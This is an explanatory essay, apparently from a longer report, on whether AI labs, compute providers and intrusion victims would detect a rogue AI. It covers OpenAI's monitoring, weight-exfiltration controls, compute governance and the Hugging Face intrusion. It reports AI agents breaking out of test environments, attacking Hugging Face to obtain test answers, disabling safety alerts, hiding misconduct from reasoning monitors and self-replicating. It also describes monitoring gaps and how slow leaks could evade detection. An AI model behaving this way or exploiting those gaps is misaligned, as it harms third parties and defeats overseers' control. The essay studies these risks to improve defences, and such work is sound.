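OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's monitoring, which now has four layers. They use little computing power on most activity and more on whatever looks suspicious. The first layer consists of probes, simple classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. They are set to catch as much as possible, even if that means false alarms, and the system also passes on a random 5% of what they don't flag. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something, an investigating agent reconstructs the case from the monitored agent's full history. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

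NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that OpenAI sends its most advanced training runs and its internal Codex traffic straight to the reviewing model, bypassing the probes. The model reviews them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to save space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart.

A comparison of this kind identified the agent in the ROME case, but somebody had to think of making it. OpenAI's system can make the comparison before anyone suspects the agent.

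The Tribune reports that OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring, which now covers all use of Codex inside the company and all reinforcement learning and evaluations of any model that matches or exceeds GPT-6 Astra. An ExploitGym run with such a model would now be monitored.

OpenAI has reported one real success. In September, a model in training found a way to the live internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened containment. This is much better evidence than the replay, because nobody knew beforehand what the model would do. But it is a single case, and it resembled the behaviour OpenAI had spent the summer learning to detect.

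Diario TI reports that false alarms have kept OpenAI from running round-the-clock alerts on everything. Only alerts from the most advanced training can reach a responder at any hour. Alerts from other activity go out during working hours, and those for internal Codex traffic are switched off. The three security alerts of the summer, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, all came on weekends. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would automatically pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes.

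Other changes make the evidence easier to interpret. In the spring, some of OpenAI's training runs had controlled access to the internet and others had none, so contact with an outside site was not suspicious in itself. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now believes the most advanced training should have no live internet access. If it keeps to that, any outside contact during that training is strong evidence that something is wrong. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a recommendation to keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can edit, so investigators can trust them.

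The monitors' weakest point may be that they depend on what the agents write. If training penalises a model whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, the model can learn to continue the misconduct without mentioning it in its reasoning. Diario TI reports that OpenAI has seen this in its own research, and so does not change a model's reward when a monitor flags it. OpenAI also says that its advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. If that continues, laboratories will have to rely more on actions and outputs, which OpenAI found to be much poorer evidence.

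An agent may also interfere with monitoring. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026), OpenAI's agents weakened and switched off alerts during internal coding work, and the company had no satisfying explanation.

### Outside assessors

Nearly everything known about these monitors comes from the company that runs them. OpenAI has begun to publish more. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. But a company can only report what it has noticed, so outsiders who want to know what it misses have to test the monitoring.

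METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, did this for three weeks from 21 July. They reported in October that the system in use up to 21 July had left gaps through which agents could escape review. The exercise was a pilot, and Diario TI notes that OpenAI could withhold anything it considered confidential.

The next step is to place assessors inside the company, where they can check its safety claims against its systems. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, has announced a pilot of this kind with OpenAI. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six claims for assessors to test. Three of them are that monitors cover every setting in which the company uses its models internally, that they would detect a rogue AI operating there, and that they can themselves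 be trusted. It is reasonable to question the last claim, since developers often build monitors from their own models.

An assessor with enough access could check the claim about coverage by comparing a list of everything the company runs with a list of what it monitors. In early July 2026, that comparison would have shown nobody was reading the reasoning of the agents in ExploitGym. The claim about detection is much harder to establish, because an assessor can only try the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has thought of. Neither check would have settled the question the on-call staff faced on 27 June, when the alert worked and they had to decide whether it mattered.

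## Whether a laboratory would notice its model's weights leaving

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from machines that OpenAI was running. An AI would need a copy of its weights on somebody else's machines to keep operating after its developer had shut it down. Security researchers use the term "weight exfiltration" for copying weights out of a developer's systems without authorisation. Sceptics think a laboratory would be more likely to notice this than anything else a rogue AI might do, because the files are very large, are stored in few places, and there are few good reasons to move them out.

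### Why a copy would stand out

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the usual starting point, draws on interviews with more than 30 experts in security and AI. The leading models of the time already took up terabytes of storage (a terabyte is a trillion bytes), and RAND expected them to grow. It argued that their size makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. A company can also gather its weights in a few places and guard them. In a follow-up, RAND found the ideas behind AI models much harder to contain, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

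If a model's weights consist of a trillion numbers, called parameters, each stored in one byte, they fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection carrying 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second would move them in 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. At 10 megabits a second, the transfer would take just over nine days.

Whether anyone would notice the weights leaving depends partly on how much other data is leaving. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, put the traffic in and out of data centres that serve AI models at "often hundreds of gigabytes per day". A transfer at 100 megabits a second would add 1,080 gigabytes a day, more than doubling the total. At 10 megabits a second it would add 108 gigabytes, a rise of about a fifth if the usual figure is 500. This comparison is rough, since the published figure counts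 traffic in both directions and some data centres are much busier than others. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) point out in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that a slow enough leak can go unnoticed within normal variation unless the detector pools evidence over time.

The length of the transfer also matters because nobody can get the weights back once they are stolen. Rinberg and colleagues note that a leak lasting days or weeks gives responders a chance to intervene, and that a model leaked over months or years may no longer be worth having by the time the transfer finishes.

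Companies have legitimate reasons to copy a whole model, such as opening a new data centre. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive, approve each copy and that the company record it. A security team could then check any very large transfer against a short list of approvals. If it found no match, only a few innocent explanations would remain, such as a mislabelled backup or a researcher who didn't get approval.

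In practice, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, though the speaker expected this to become rarer. Each extra copy gives the laboratory another place to monitor for weights leaving.

### What laboratories say they do

RAND described five levels of security, from a system that can keep out amateurs to one that might withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. At the third level, even authorised staff can access the weights only through software that restricts what comes out, and at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code. At the fourth level, hardware limits the total data leaving the protected machines each year to perhaps 5% of the size of the weights.

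For the one-terabyte model, 5% is 50 gigabytes a year, so a full copy would take 20 years. RAND advises companies to set the limit as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is, because a compressed or partial copy might still be dangerous.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Differences in traffic may explain the disagreement. A data centre that sent its customers 200 gigabytes of answers a day would use up a yearly limit of 50 gigabytes in six hours, so a strict limit is much easier to impose on machines used for research than on machines that serve the public.

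Anthropic has published enough about its controls to compare them with RAND's. It was the first company to adopt a safety framework of its kind, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to the weights. It had also begun to limit outbound data, so that its systems could block traffic when unusual volumes suggested that weights were leaving. It called these limits preliminary, but expected them eventually to be tight enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would struggle to finish copying the weights before someone noticed.

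Anthropic's October 2024 plans, still in its published policy history (Anthropic, 2026), also included central logs, automatic detection of access to the weights, and decoy files made to look like weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so an alert from one should rarely be false. RAND listed decoys too, but reported that many experts believe they don't work.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a document from the company, gives a more recent list of ten controls, including outbound limits, approval by two people, hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts, and central monitoring for anomalies. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten and did not say which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the outbound limits, on which the sceptic's argument most depends, have serious exceptions.

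In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet reach its fifth security level, and that still seems to be true. Anthropic designs its protections to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, and says that neither it nor any other leading developer can reliably stop the most capable states. It expects protecting its models to get harder as it spreads them over more data centres with uneven security, and as attackers gain better AI.

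But some of the work RAND called for has begun. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments cut off from outside networks and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. In May, after early discussions, it had been sceptical that isolation was feasible within one or two years.

Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether the answers its models give to users come from a particular set of weights. Rinberg and colleagues proposed such a check in 2025, in which a separate, trusted computer reruns requests and looks for answers that the model would not have produced. This suits machines that serve the public, where a strict limit on outgoing data would hinder customers. For a one-terabyte model sending out 1,000 gigabytes a day, they estimated that the check would increase the time needed to copy the weights out covertly from about one day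 to more than 200. They tested it on models with at most 30 billion parameters, so the estimate for a model over 30 times larger is an extrapolation.

A control can also be switched off without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic processed its data-labelling contractors' traffic without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. The lapse didn't involve weights, but a company could lose its limits on outbound data in the same way, and the first sign might be a copy of the model somewhere else.

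### The record of theft

By 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked. A language model from Meta appeared online in March 2023, and the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024. In both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders, so limits on data leaving its own systems would not have prevented either leak.

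As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a later theft of a leading developer's weights, and there is no confirmed case of a model copying its own weights out of its developer's systems.

Some incidents that sound like weight theft involve only unauthorized access to a model. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key for its models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The contractors had had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and The Next Web reports that nobody took any weights. Even a perfect alarm on the weights would not have gone off, because the contractors used the model without moving them.

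In July, senior US officials accused Chinese companies of "stealing" American models. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* explains that they meant distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without taking its weights.

Because no thefts have been confirmed, we can be fairly confident that nobody has openly leaked a leading closed model since early 2024, but we can be much less confident that nobody holds a secret copy. Someone who posted a leading model online would soon attract attention. A government that stole one would keep quiet, and the laboratory might not know or might not say. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the sophisticated state operations they knew of had never become public. If a model had copied itself, the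 copy could also go unnoticed, at least until it needed processors to run on.

### Systems that have no need to leave

An alarm on departing weights can catch only a system that tries to leave, and a system can do a great deal of harm without leaving. The agents that broke into Hugging Face reached many systems they weren't allowed to use, including some of OpenAI's own, while the models behind them kept running on OpenAI's computers. The agents only had to send commands over the internet, which are tiny compared with a terabyte of weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems from a test environment, also without moving their weights.

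The alarm also doesn't apply to models whose developers publish the weights, as Chinese companies often do. Anyone can download and run such a model, so there is nothing to steal. RAND left these models out of its analysis for that reason.

Harm can also stay inside the laboratory. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The company's automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the agent's work. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started more agents that could act without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs.

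The staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. If the agent had read files instead of deleting jobs, the staff might have had nothing to notice, and limits on outbound data would not have helped.

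For systems that stay inside, a laboratory has to rely on monitoring what its agents do. According to the same commentary, in the summer of 2026 Anthropic's monitor reviewed 25% of the more consequential actions by common types of coding agent, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models used tools. At the lower rate, a single bad action would probably go unread, though an agent that misbehaves repeatedly has more chances to be seen.

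An agent that does try to take the weights may start from inside too. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covers sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded them only if a state had recruited or compromised them. An agent that works in the company's systems every day with valid credentials is more like an employee than an outside intruder, so a standard that doesn't cover skilled, dishonest employees gives little assurance about a skilled agent with similar access.

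Under its newer plans, Anthropic aims by January 2027 to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

### A thief, a spy or the model itself

If the alarm works and an engineer sees a terabyte being sent to an unknown address without recorded approval, the engineer would know at once that something was wrong, but would probably suspect a thief or a spy. RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to steal weights was written with hackers, employees and governments in mind, and there is no confirmed case of a model stealing its own weights.

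Suppose, using invented numbers, that before any alert, theft by people is 100 times as likely as a model copying itself. The files are the same size in either case, so the alert would look much the same, and the odds would stay at about 100 to 1 in favour of a human thief. But the alert would be very strong evidence against an innocent transfer, so the laboratory would quickly notice that something was wrong, even if it took longer to identify who or what was responsible.

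At first the mistake would cost little, because blocking the traffic and cancelling the credentials would stop a model as well as a thief. The trouble would come later. Investigators might spend weeks interviewing staff and looking for stolen passwords while the model kept running with most of its access. It could then try again by another route. (OpenAI's agents were back on the internet soon after the company repaired its package repository in July.)

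The access logs should show which account requested the weights, but that identifies the culprit only if each agent has its own account and nobody else can use it. OpenAI's agents shared a credential for fetching packages, and a spy with a stolen password would appear in the logs as the employee who owns it. To tell whether an agent or a spy took the weights, investigators would have to compare the account's activity with the agents' own records, as the ROME team did with its firewall alerts. They might not think to do so if a spy already seemed to explain the evidence.

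## Whether monitoring compute would expose a rogue AI

Sceptics expect that even if a model's weights left a laboratory unnoticed, the owners of the processors it ran on would eventually notice an unexplained bill or a customer they couldn't identify. The strength of this argument depends on how much computing the AI needs.

### The cost of a thousand copies

Suppose that a rogue AI runs 1,000 copies of itself, and that a server with eight processors can run 20 copies at a time. (Copies on the same server can share one set of weights, much as a chatbot's customers do.) The AI then needs 50 servers, or 400 processors. At $3 an hour for each processor, the rent is:

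400 × $3 × 24 = $28,800 a day

That is about $10.5 million a year. The rental price is realistic, because Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, put the rent for two H100s, a widely used Nvidia processor, at $5 to $8 an hour. The figure of 20 copies per server is only an assumption, and it affects the total more than the rental price does. The AI would need 40 processors at $2,880 a day if a server could run 200 copies, but 4,000 processors at $288,000 a day if a server could run only two.

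Whether anyone notices a rogue AI's use of computing power depends on who gets the bill. If an AI hijacked a small company's cloud account and ran 400 processors for $28,800 a day, the company would be alarmed as soon as somebody looked at the account. It would probably blame cryptocurrency miners, who run up the same kind of bill. The cloud provider has less reason to look, because it would be earning money from the processors, and they would be only 0.4% of its stock if it had 100,000 to rent out.

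A rogue AI could also start much smaller. Some capable open models run on a single older processor, which Air and colleagues price at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. Many companies' cloud bills vary by more than that without anyone looking into why.

### Whether an AI could get the processors

METR introduced this scenario in 2024 as "rogue replication". According to Air and colleagues, METR treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Researchers have since tested models to see how much of this they can do.

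The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simplified tasks, including buying compute from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. They were best at obtaining money and compute, and struggled to install themselves on the compute and keep access to it. This slightly weakens the sceptic's case, because identity checks apply at the stage where the models did best.

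Air and colleagues, working with the research group Palisade, tested a longer sequence in May 2026, telling agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Qwen3.6-27B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, succeeded 33% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, but it was installing an open Qwen model because it had no access to its own weights. Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded 6% of the time. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B took 2 hours and 41 minutes to copy itself to three machines in succession without human help, ending up on three continents.

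These targets were easy because the servers had none of the usual defences and the researchers told the agents which server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable servers with suitable processors. The experiment also does not show that a model would try this on its own initiative, and the researchers note that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests.

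A defender could in principle see large file transfers, unusual processor use and new AI software starting up, but companies working with AI produce all of these signs every day. Each copy also took only 30 to 60 minutes to make, while Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If every copy made another copy each hour, one would become 1,024 in ten hours. The supply of vulnerable servers would probably limit the spread long before detection did.

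A rogue AI that broke into a server its victim owned outright wouldn't generate the unexplained rental bill that the sceptic expects. The owner might notice that other jobs had slowed down or that the server was using more electricity, but would have no particular reason to suspect an AI.

### From the chip to the customer

The records begin when somebody sells a chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that could help the United States enforce its limits on who may have advanced AI chips. The government, the exporter or an outside auditor could trace a sample of chips through invoices and shipping papers. Inspectors could visit a data centre and compare serial numbers. Trusted servers at known locations could also time a chip's response, because a distant chip can't respond as quickly as a near one.

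People can cheat some of these checks. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already left the country. But even perfect checks would only establish that each chip was in the right place, so they would miss an AI that rented processors or broke into them without moving them.

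A cloud provider knows which account is using which machines, for how long, and how much the customer owes. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), software can use such records to distinguish AI training from other work, and large training runs also draw a lot of power for long periods. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise what they are doing. One provider's records also don't cover another provider's machines or privately owned ones.

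A more basic problem is that these methods look for training, and a rogue AI that is only running copies of itself isn't training anything. If a provider learned that a customer was running AI models on rented AI processors, that would be weak evidence of a rogue AI, with a likelihood ratio close to 1 in Bayes' rule, because most customers for those processors do the same.

A provider could look instead for unusually heavy use of a model, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) leaves open whether dangerous use would be heavy enough to stand out. The provider would learn far more by reading the model's output. If the provider hosts the model, an automated system could keep and inspect logs only when it detected signs of particular kinds of misuse. If customers rent bare hardware and run their own models, the technology to monitor them while protecting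 their privacy may not be ready, and monitoring on the necessary scale may be neither legal nor commercially viable.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes requiring cloud providers to check the identity of customers who use more than a certain amount of compute, and to report suspicious activity. Banks already follow similar "know your customer" rules, which governments introduced to combat money laundering and other financial crime. The aim of the proposal is to control who can train the most advanced models.

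An identity check might well stop a rogue AI from opening a cloud account, because an AI has no legal identity and would need somebody else's or a false one. The check does much less about existing accounts. Avellar and Grunewald treat identity checks on chip buyers as a screen before a sale and caution that they can't serve as ongoing monitoring. The same limit applies when a cloud customer passes a check and its agent starts misbehaving months later, because the customer is still who it claimed to be.

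Avellar and Grunewald also propose audits of how much capacity providers supply to each customer, and comparisons between a customer's declared use and its line of business. They rate the audits as moderately effective and the comparisons as having low effectiveness. Whether either check would expose a rogue AI would depend on whose account it was using. An auditor would question a dental practice renting 400 AI processors, but not an AI start-up doing the same. Use spread over several providers would be harder to detect. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) makes this point about training runs split this way, which providers would struggle to detect without sharing information with one another.

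*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes the proposal that comes closest to catching a rogue AI on authorised machines. An outside party would record a digital fingerprint and the time of all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for that traffic. The scheme is meant to catch operators who break agreements on AI, but an AI that secretly started its own job would also create traffic that the operator couldn't match to its declared work.

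Monitoring could miss an agent that misbehaves inside a declared job, because the agent's traffic does come from that job. OpenAI could truthfully have declared its ExploitGym run, and the attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as traffic from that run. The proposal explicitly does not cover whether declared work is allowed.

### The US rule on remote access

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires suppliers of advanced chips to consider who uses them remotely. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that remote access generally means using chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity. The Commerce Department had previously advised that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity in this way.

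The new licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export or transfer the chips if it knows they will go into a data centre serving certain foreign customers above a threshold. Those customers are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power, or about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

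The rule should produce more records. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the government expects suppliers to obtain and keep evidence of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before going ahead. An earlier rule, from January 2026, set similar requirements for sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists among them a description of the buyer's customer checks and the names of intended remote users in certain countries.

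An investigator who suspected an account could use such records to find out who was supposed to be behind it, but the records are unlikely to make anyone suspicious. The rule is about where a customer's owners are, so a rogue AI using the account of a company in Ohio wouldn't trigger the licence requirement. A Chinese company's account wouldn't trigger it either if the data centre supplied only 400 H100s to such customers in total.

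*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) focuses on even larger workloads, those that would occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. Its methods don't necessarily cover small-scale use of advanced models, because checking that could require intruding into smaller clusters and even consumer hardware.

| Amount of computing | Processors | Rent per day at $3 an hour each |
|---|---|---|
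| One server | 8 | $576 |
| 1,000 copies, at 20 per server | 400 | $28,800 |
| Threshold in the US rule | about 750 | about $54,000 |
| "Large-scale" use in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | 2,000 or more | $144,000 or more |

These thresholds are reasonable for their purposes, since training a leading model takes many chips. But a rogue AI could run a thousand copies of itself without reaching any of them.

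### The 75-cent discrepancy at Berkeley

A very small amount of computing has exposed an intruder before. In August 1986, the accounts for the shared computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, a research institute in California, were off by 75 cents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring*. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer at the laboratory, spent three days looking for the cause and found that somebody had got into the computers over the telephone lines.

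*Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how the laboratory's accounting program couldn't balance its books because somebody had added an account without a billing address. Soon afterwards, the National Computer Security Center reported that someone from the laboratory had tried to break into one of its computers. Stoll and his colleagues deleted the account, but then found somebody with a system manager's powers trying to change the accounting records.

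They suspected a student prankster at the nearby University of California. They let the intruder keep connecting while they recorded what he typed on printers attached to the incoming lines and began tracing his calls. They traced them to Oakland and then to a defence contractor in Virginia, whose modems he was using. The contractor's telephone records showed that the attacks had started many months before anyone at Berkeley noticed. When the contractor tightened access to its modems, the intruder came back by other routes, which led to Germany.

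There had been signs of this. The team had timed how long signals took to reach the intruder and return, as the location check for chips does, and the delay suggested he was overseas. He sometimes used German passwords, and he preferred AT&T's versions of commands to Berkeley's. Stoll wrote that each clue was baffling at the time because everyone assumed the intruder was a Berkeley student.

The intruder's calls were too short for technicians to trace them to a particular telephone. Stoll, at his girlfriend's suggestion, planted fake documents about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile-defence programme. The intruder spent more than an hour reading them, which gave the technicians time to complete the trace to Hanover, nearly a year after it began. West German authorities eventually arrested three hackers who had allegedly sold military passwords to the Soviet Union.

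The accounts showed within days that somebody was using the computers without permission, but almost nothing about who it was. To identify the intruder, Stoll needed help from telephone companies, network operators and police in two countries, and many of the organisations he approached thought the problem was somebody else's. The police were fairly uninterested until he could put a figure on the losses. The intruder attacked about 450 computers over ten months and got into more than 30, yet only five sites contacted the laboratory about an attempted break-in.

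A cloud provider today could trace an account much faster. It would also be more likely to close an unpaid account, and the investigation might end there. Stoll's team identified their intruder because they let him carry on. If they had locked him out, they might have kept believing he was a student.

The small size of the discrepancy may have helped. "If it had been $1,000 off, I wouldn't have thought anything of it," Stoll told the Los Angeles Times. He compared a large error to a collapsed house, which people would blame on an earthquake, and a small one to a termite hole, which they would investigate. The laboratory's books were also supposed to balance, so even 75 cents needed an explanation. A company's cloud bill goes up and down with its work, so nobody can spot a discrepancy in it without knowing what the total should have been.

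### Compute that somebody has already paid for

Unlike the Berkeley intruder, the agents in the best-documented incidents of 2026 mostly used computer time that someone had agreed to pay for. OpenAI was paying for its agents' processors whether the agents attacked Hugging Face or stayed inside the test. In the ROME case, the processors were already running and cost the same whether or not they mined cryptocurrency.

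A company could look for unauthorized use of its compute by comparing the amount it pays for with the work it gets. If a training run suddenly needs a tenth more processor time, something else may be using the extra time. The increase would be worth checking, but engineers would have to rule out faulty hardware, inefficient code and harder tasks before they could infer much about an agent from it. An agent that did its assigned work and also did something harmful with a few commands might not noticeably change the amount of compute used.

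An AI that paid for the computing it rented would be even harder to find from the accounts. If it stole the money, the victim might raise the alarm. Running 1,000 copies would cost $10.5 million a year, but ten copies would cost only about $105,000, which the AI might earn by doing ordinary online work under a false name. Its clients would get the work they paid for, and the cloud provider would see a small customer that paid on time.

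## What the victim of an intrusion sees

An organisation that a rogue AI breaks into can see only the traces on its own machines. It can't read the developer's logs or check anyone else's compute bill. Hugging Face was in that position in July 2026, and it has described what it saw in enough detail to show how much a victim can work out.

### How the intrusion surfaced

Hugging Face's security tools produce a stream of minor signals every day, most of which mean nothing, and the company uses a language model to sort through them. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that it discovered the intrusion when its software linked several weak signals from different systems into one pattern.

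Correlating signs of a break-in works because the likelihood ratios of independent signs multiply. Suppose that an odd file read, an unusual use of a credential and unexpected outgoing traffic are each ten times as likely during a break-in as on a normal day. No single sign would justify waking someone, but all three together are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely during a break-in, provided that no ordinary event, such as a software update, tends to cause them all at once.

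Later accounts of the detection are less flattering. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several security tools produced signals, but the severity of the alerts stayed too low and the signals were not connected during the attack. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* reports instead that the software detected the attack but the staff did not notice the alert. In both accounts, the company had the evidence before anyone acted on it.

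The delay was probably due in part to the weekend. The agents first obtained credentials from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. By 22:43 that night they had administrator rights over several clusters (groups of connected servers). Their last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday. On Thursday, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests that people began responding on Monday. It also announced that serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes, "any day of the week", so weekend alerts probably had not worked that way before. Someone who answered an alert on Saturday afternoon could have acted before the agents gained their widest access.

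On 27 July Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. For the first two days the agents worked elsewhere, mainly from a computer they had taken over on another company's service. They were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days. On 11 July alone they took 7,677 actions, an average of more than five a minute.

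Most of those actions led nowhere, but they made the intrusion harder to follow. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by the blogger skybrian, quotes the company describing the successful route as hidden among thousands of failures. The agents had also encoded much of what they sent. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken, and investigators found the rest after working out the encoding.

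There was too much material to go through by hand in a reasonable time, so the investigators used AI. They began with commercial models, which refused much of the work because the material looked like an attack. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, on its own machines, and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. A hospital probably wouldn't have a model of that size ready, or staff who could set one up during an emergency.

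The company also had an advantage that few victims get. While ending the intrusion, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the computer they had been using as a base. It counted 17,600 actions from those logs, which it matched against its own records. With its own records alone, it would have known much less about what the agents had tried.

### How far the first reading was right

By 16 July, three days after the last recorded action, Hugging Face had concluded that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. It thought somebody had built the system on a tool for security research. Both conclusions were close to the truth, since the agents were taking a hacking test.

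The victim did not know which model was involved. It suggested either a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open model that had none. It assumed there was an attacker in both cases, and it reported the crime to law enforcement. It did not list the correct explanation, that a leading AI company had lost control of its own models during a test.

On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) likewise described the case as one of the first cyberattacks driven by an AI agent, and as a shift from AI-assisted to AI-led hacking.

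Hugging Face noticed the anomaly, traced it to an AI system and warned others, but it did not recognise that the AI was acting without authorisation. It had little chance of doing so, because whether an agent is rogue depends on what its developer and operator wanted, and the victim has no record of that. A criminal who told an agent to steal the same files could have left the same traces on Hugging Face's servers.

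Immersive Labs' *The robot did it* questions whether a victim can know that an agent acted autonomously. Speed and volume show that the attack was automated, but not whether a person was rewriting the agent's instructions between runs or restarting the runs that failed. This is a fair objection to the confidence of the 16 July statement, although it turned out to be right. By 27 July Hugging Face could write that no human had directed the individual steps, but OpenAI had by then contributed to the account.

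Hugging Face's records contained a clue to the motive. The only customer content the agents accessed was in five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym, the test they were taking, or to CyberGym, a related one. Criminals usually want something they can sell, and the answers to a test of AI hacking are most useful to somebody taking it. The choice of datasets should have shifted suspicion towards organisations that test AI models. It would not have identified OpenAI, or shown that the organisation responsible for the agents hadn't ordered the theft.

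Another oddity was less helpful in identifying the intruder. Adrien Carreira, one of the investigators, told Forlini that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it requested only a simulation. Neither an agent that only wanted test answers nor a careful spy would have a reason to break things.

Hugging Face also couldn't see how many agents it was dealing with, and wrote mostly of "the agent", even in its July 27 account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found from OpenAI's records that many agents had coordinated the attack through their message board, but to Hugging Face they looked like one persistent intruder.

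### The match on 20 July

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the breach as a worried customer, the day after the disclosure. The enquiry didn't lead either company to connect the breach with OpenAI's tests. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI, but OpenAI's later technical report gives 17 July.

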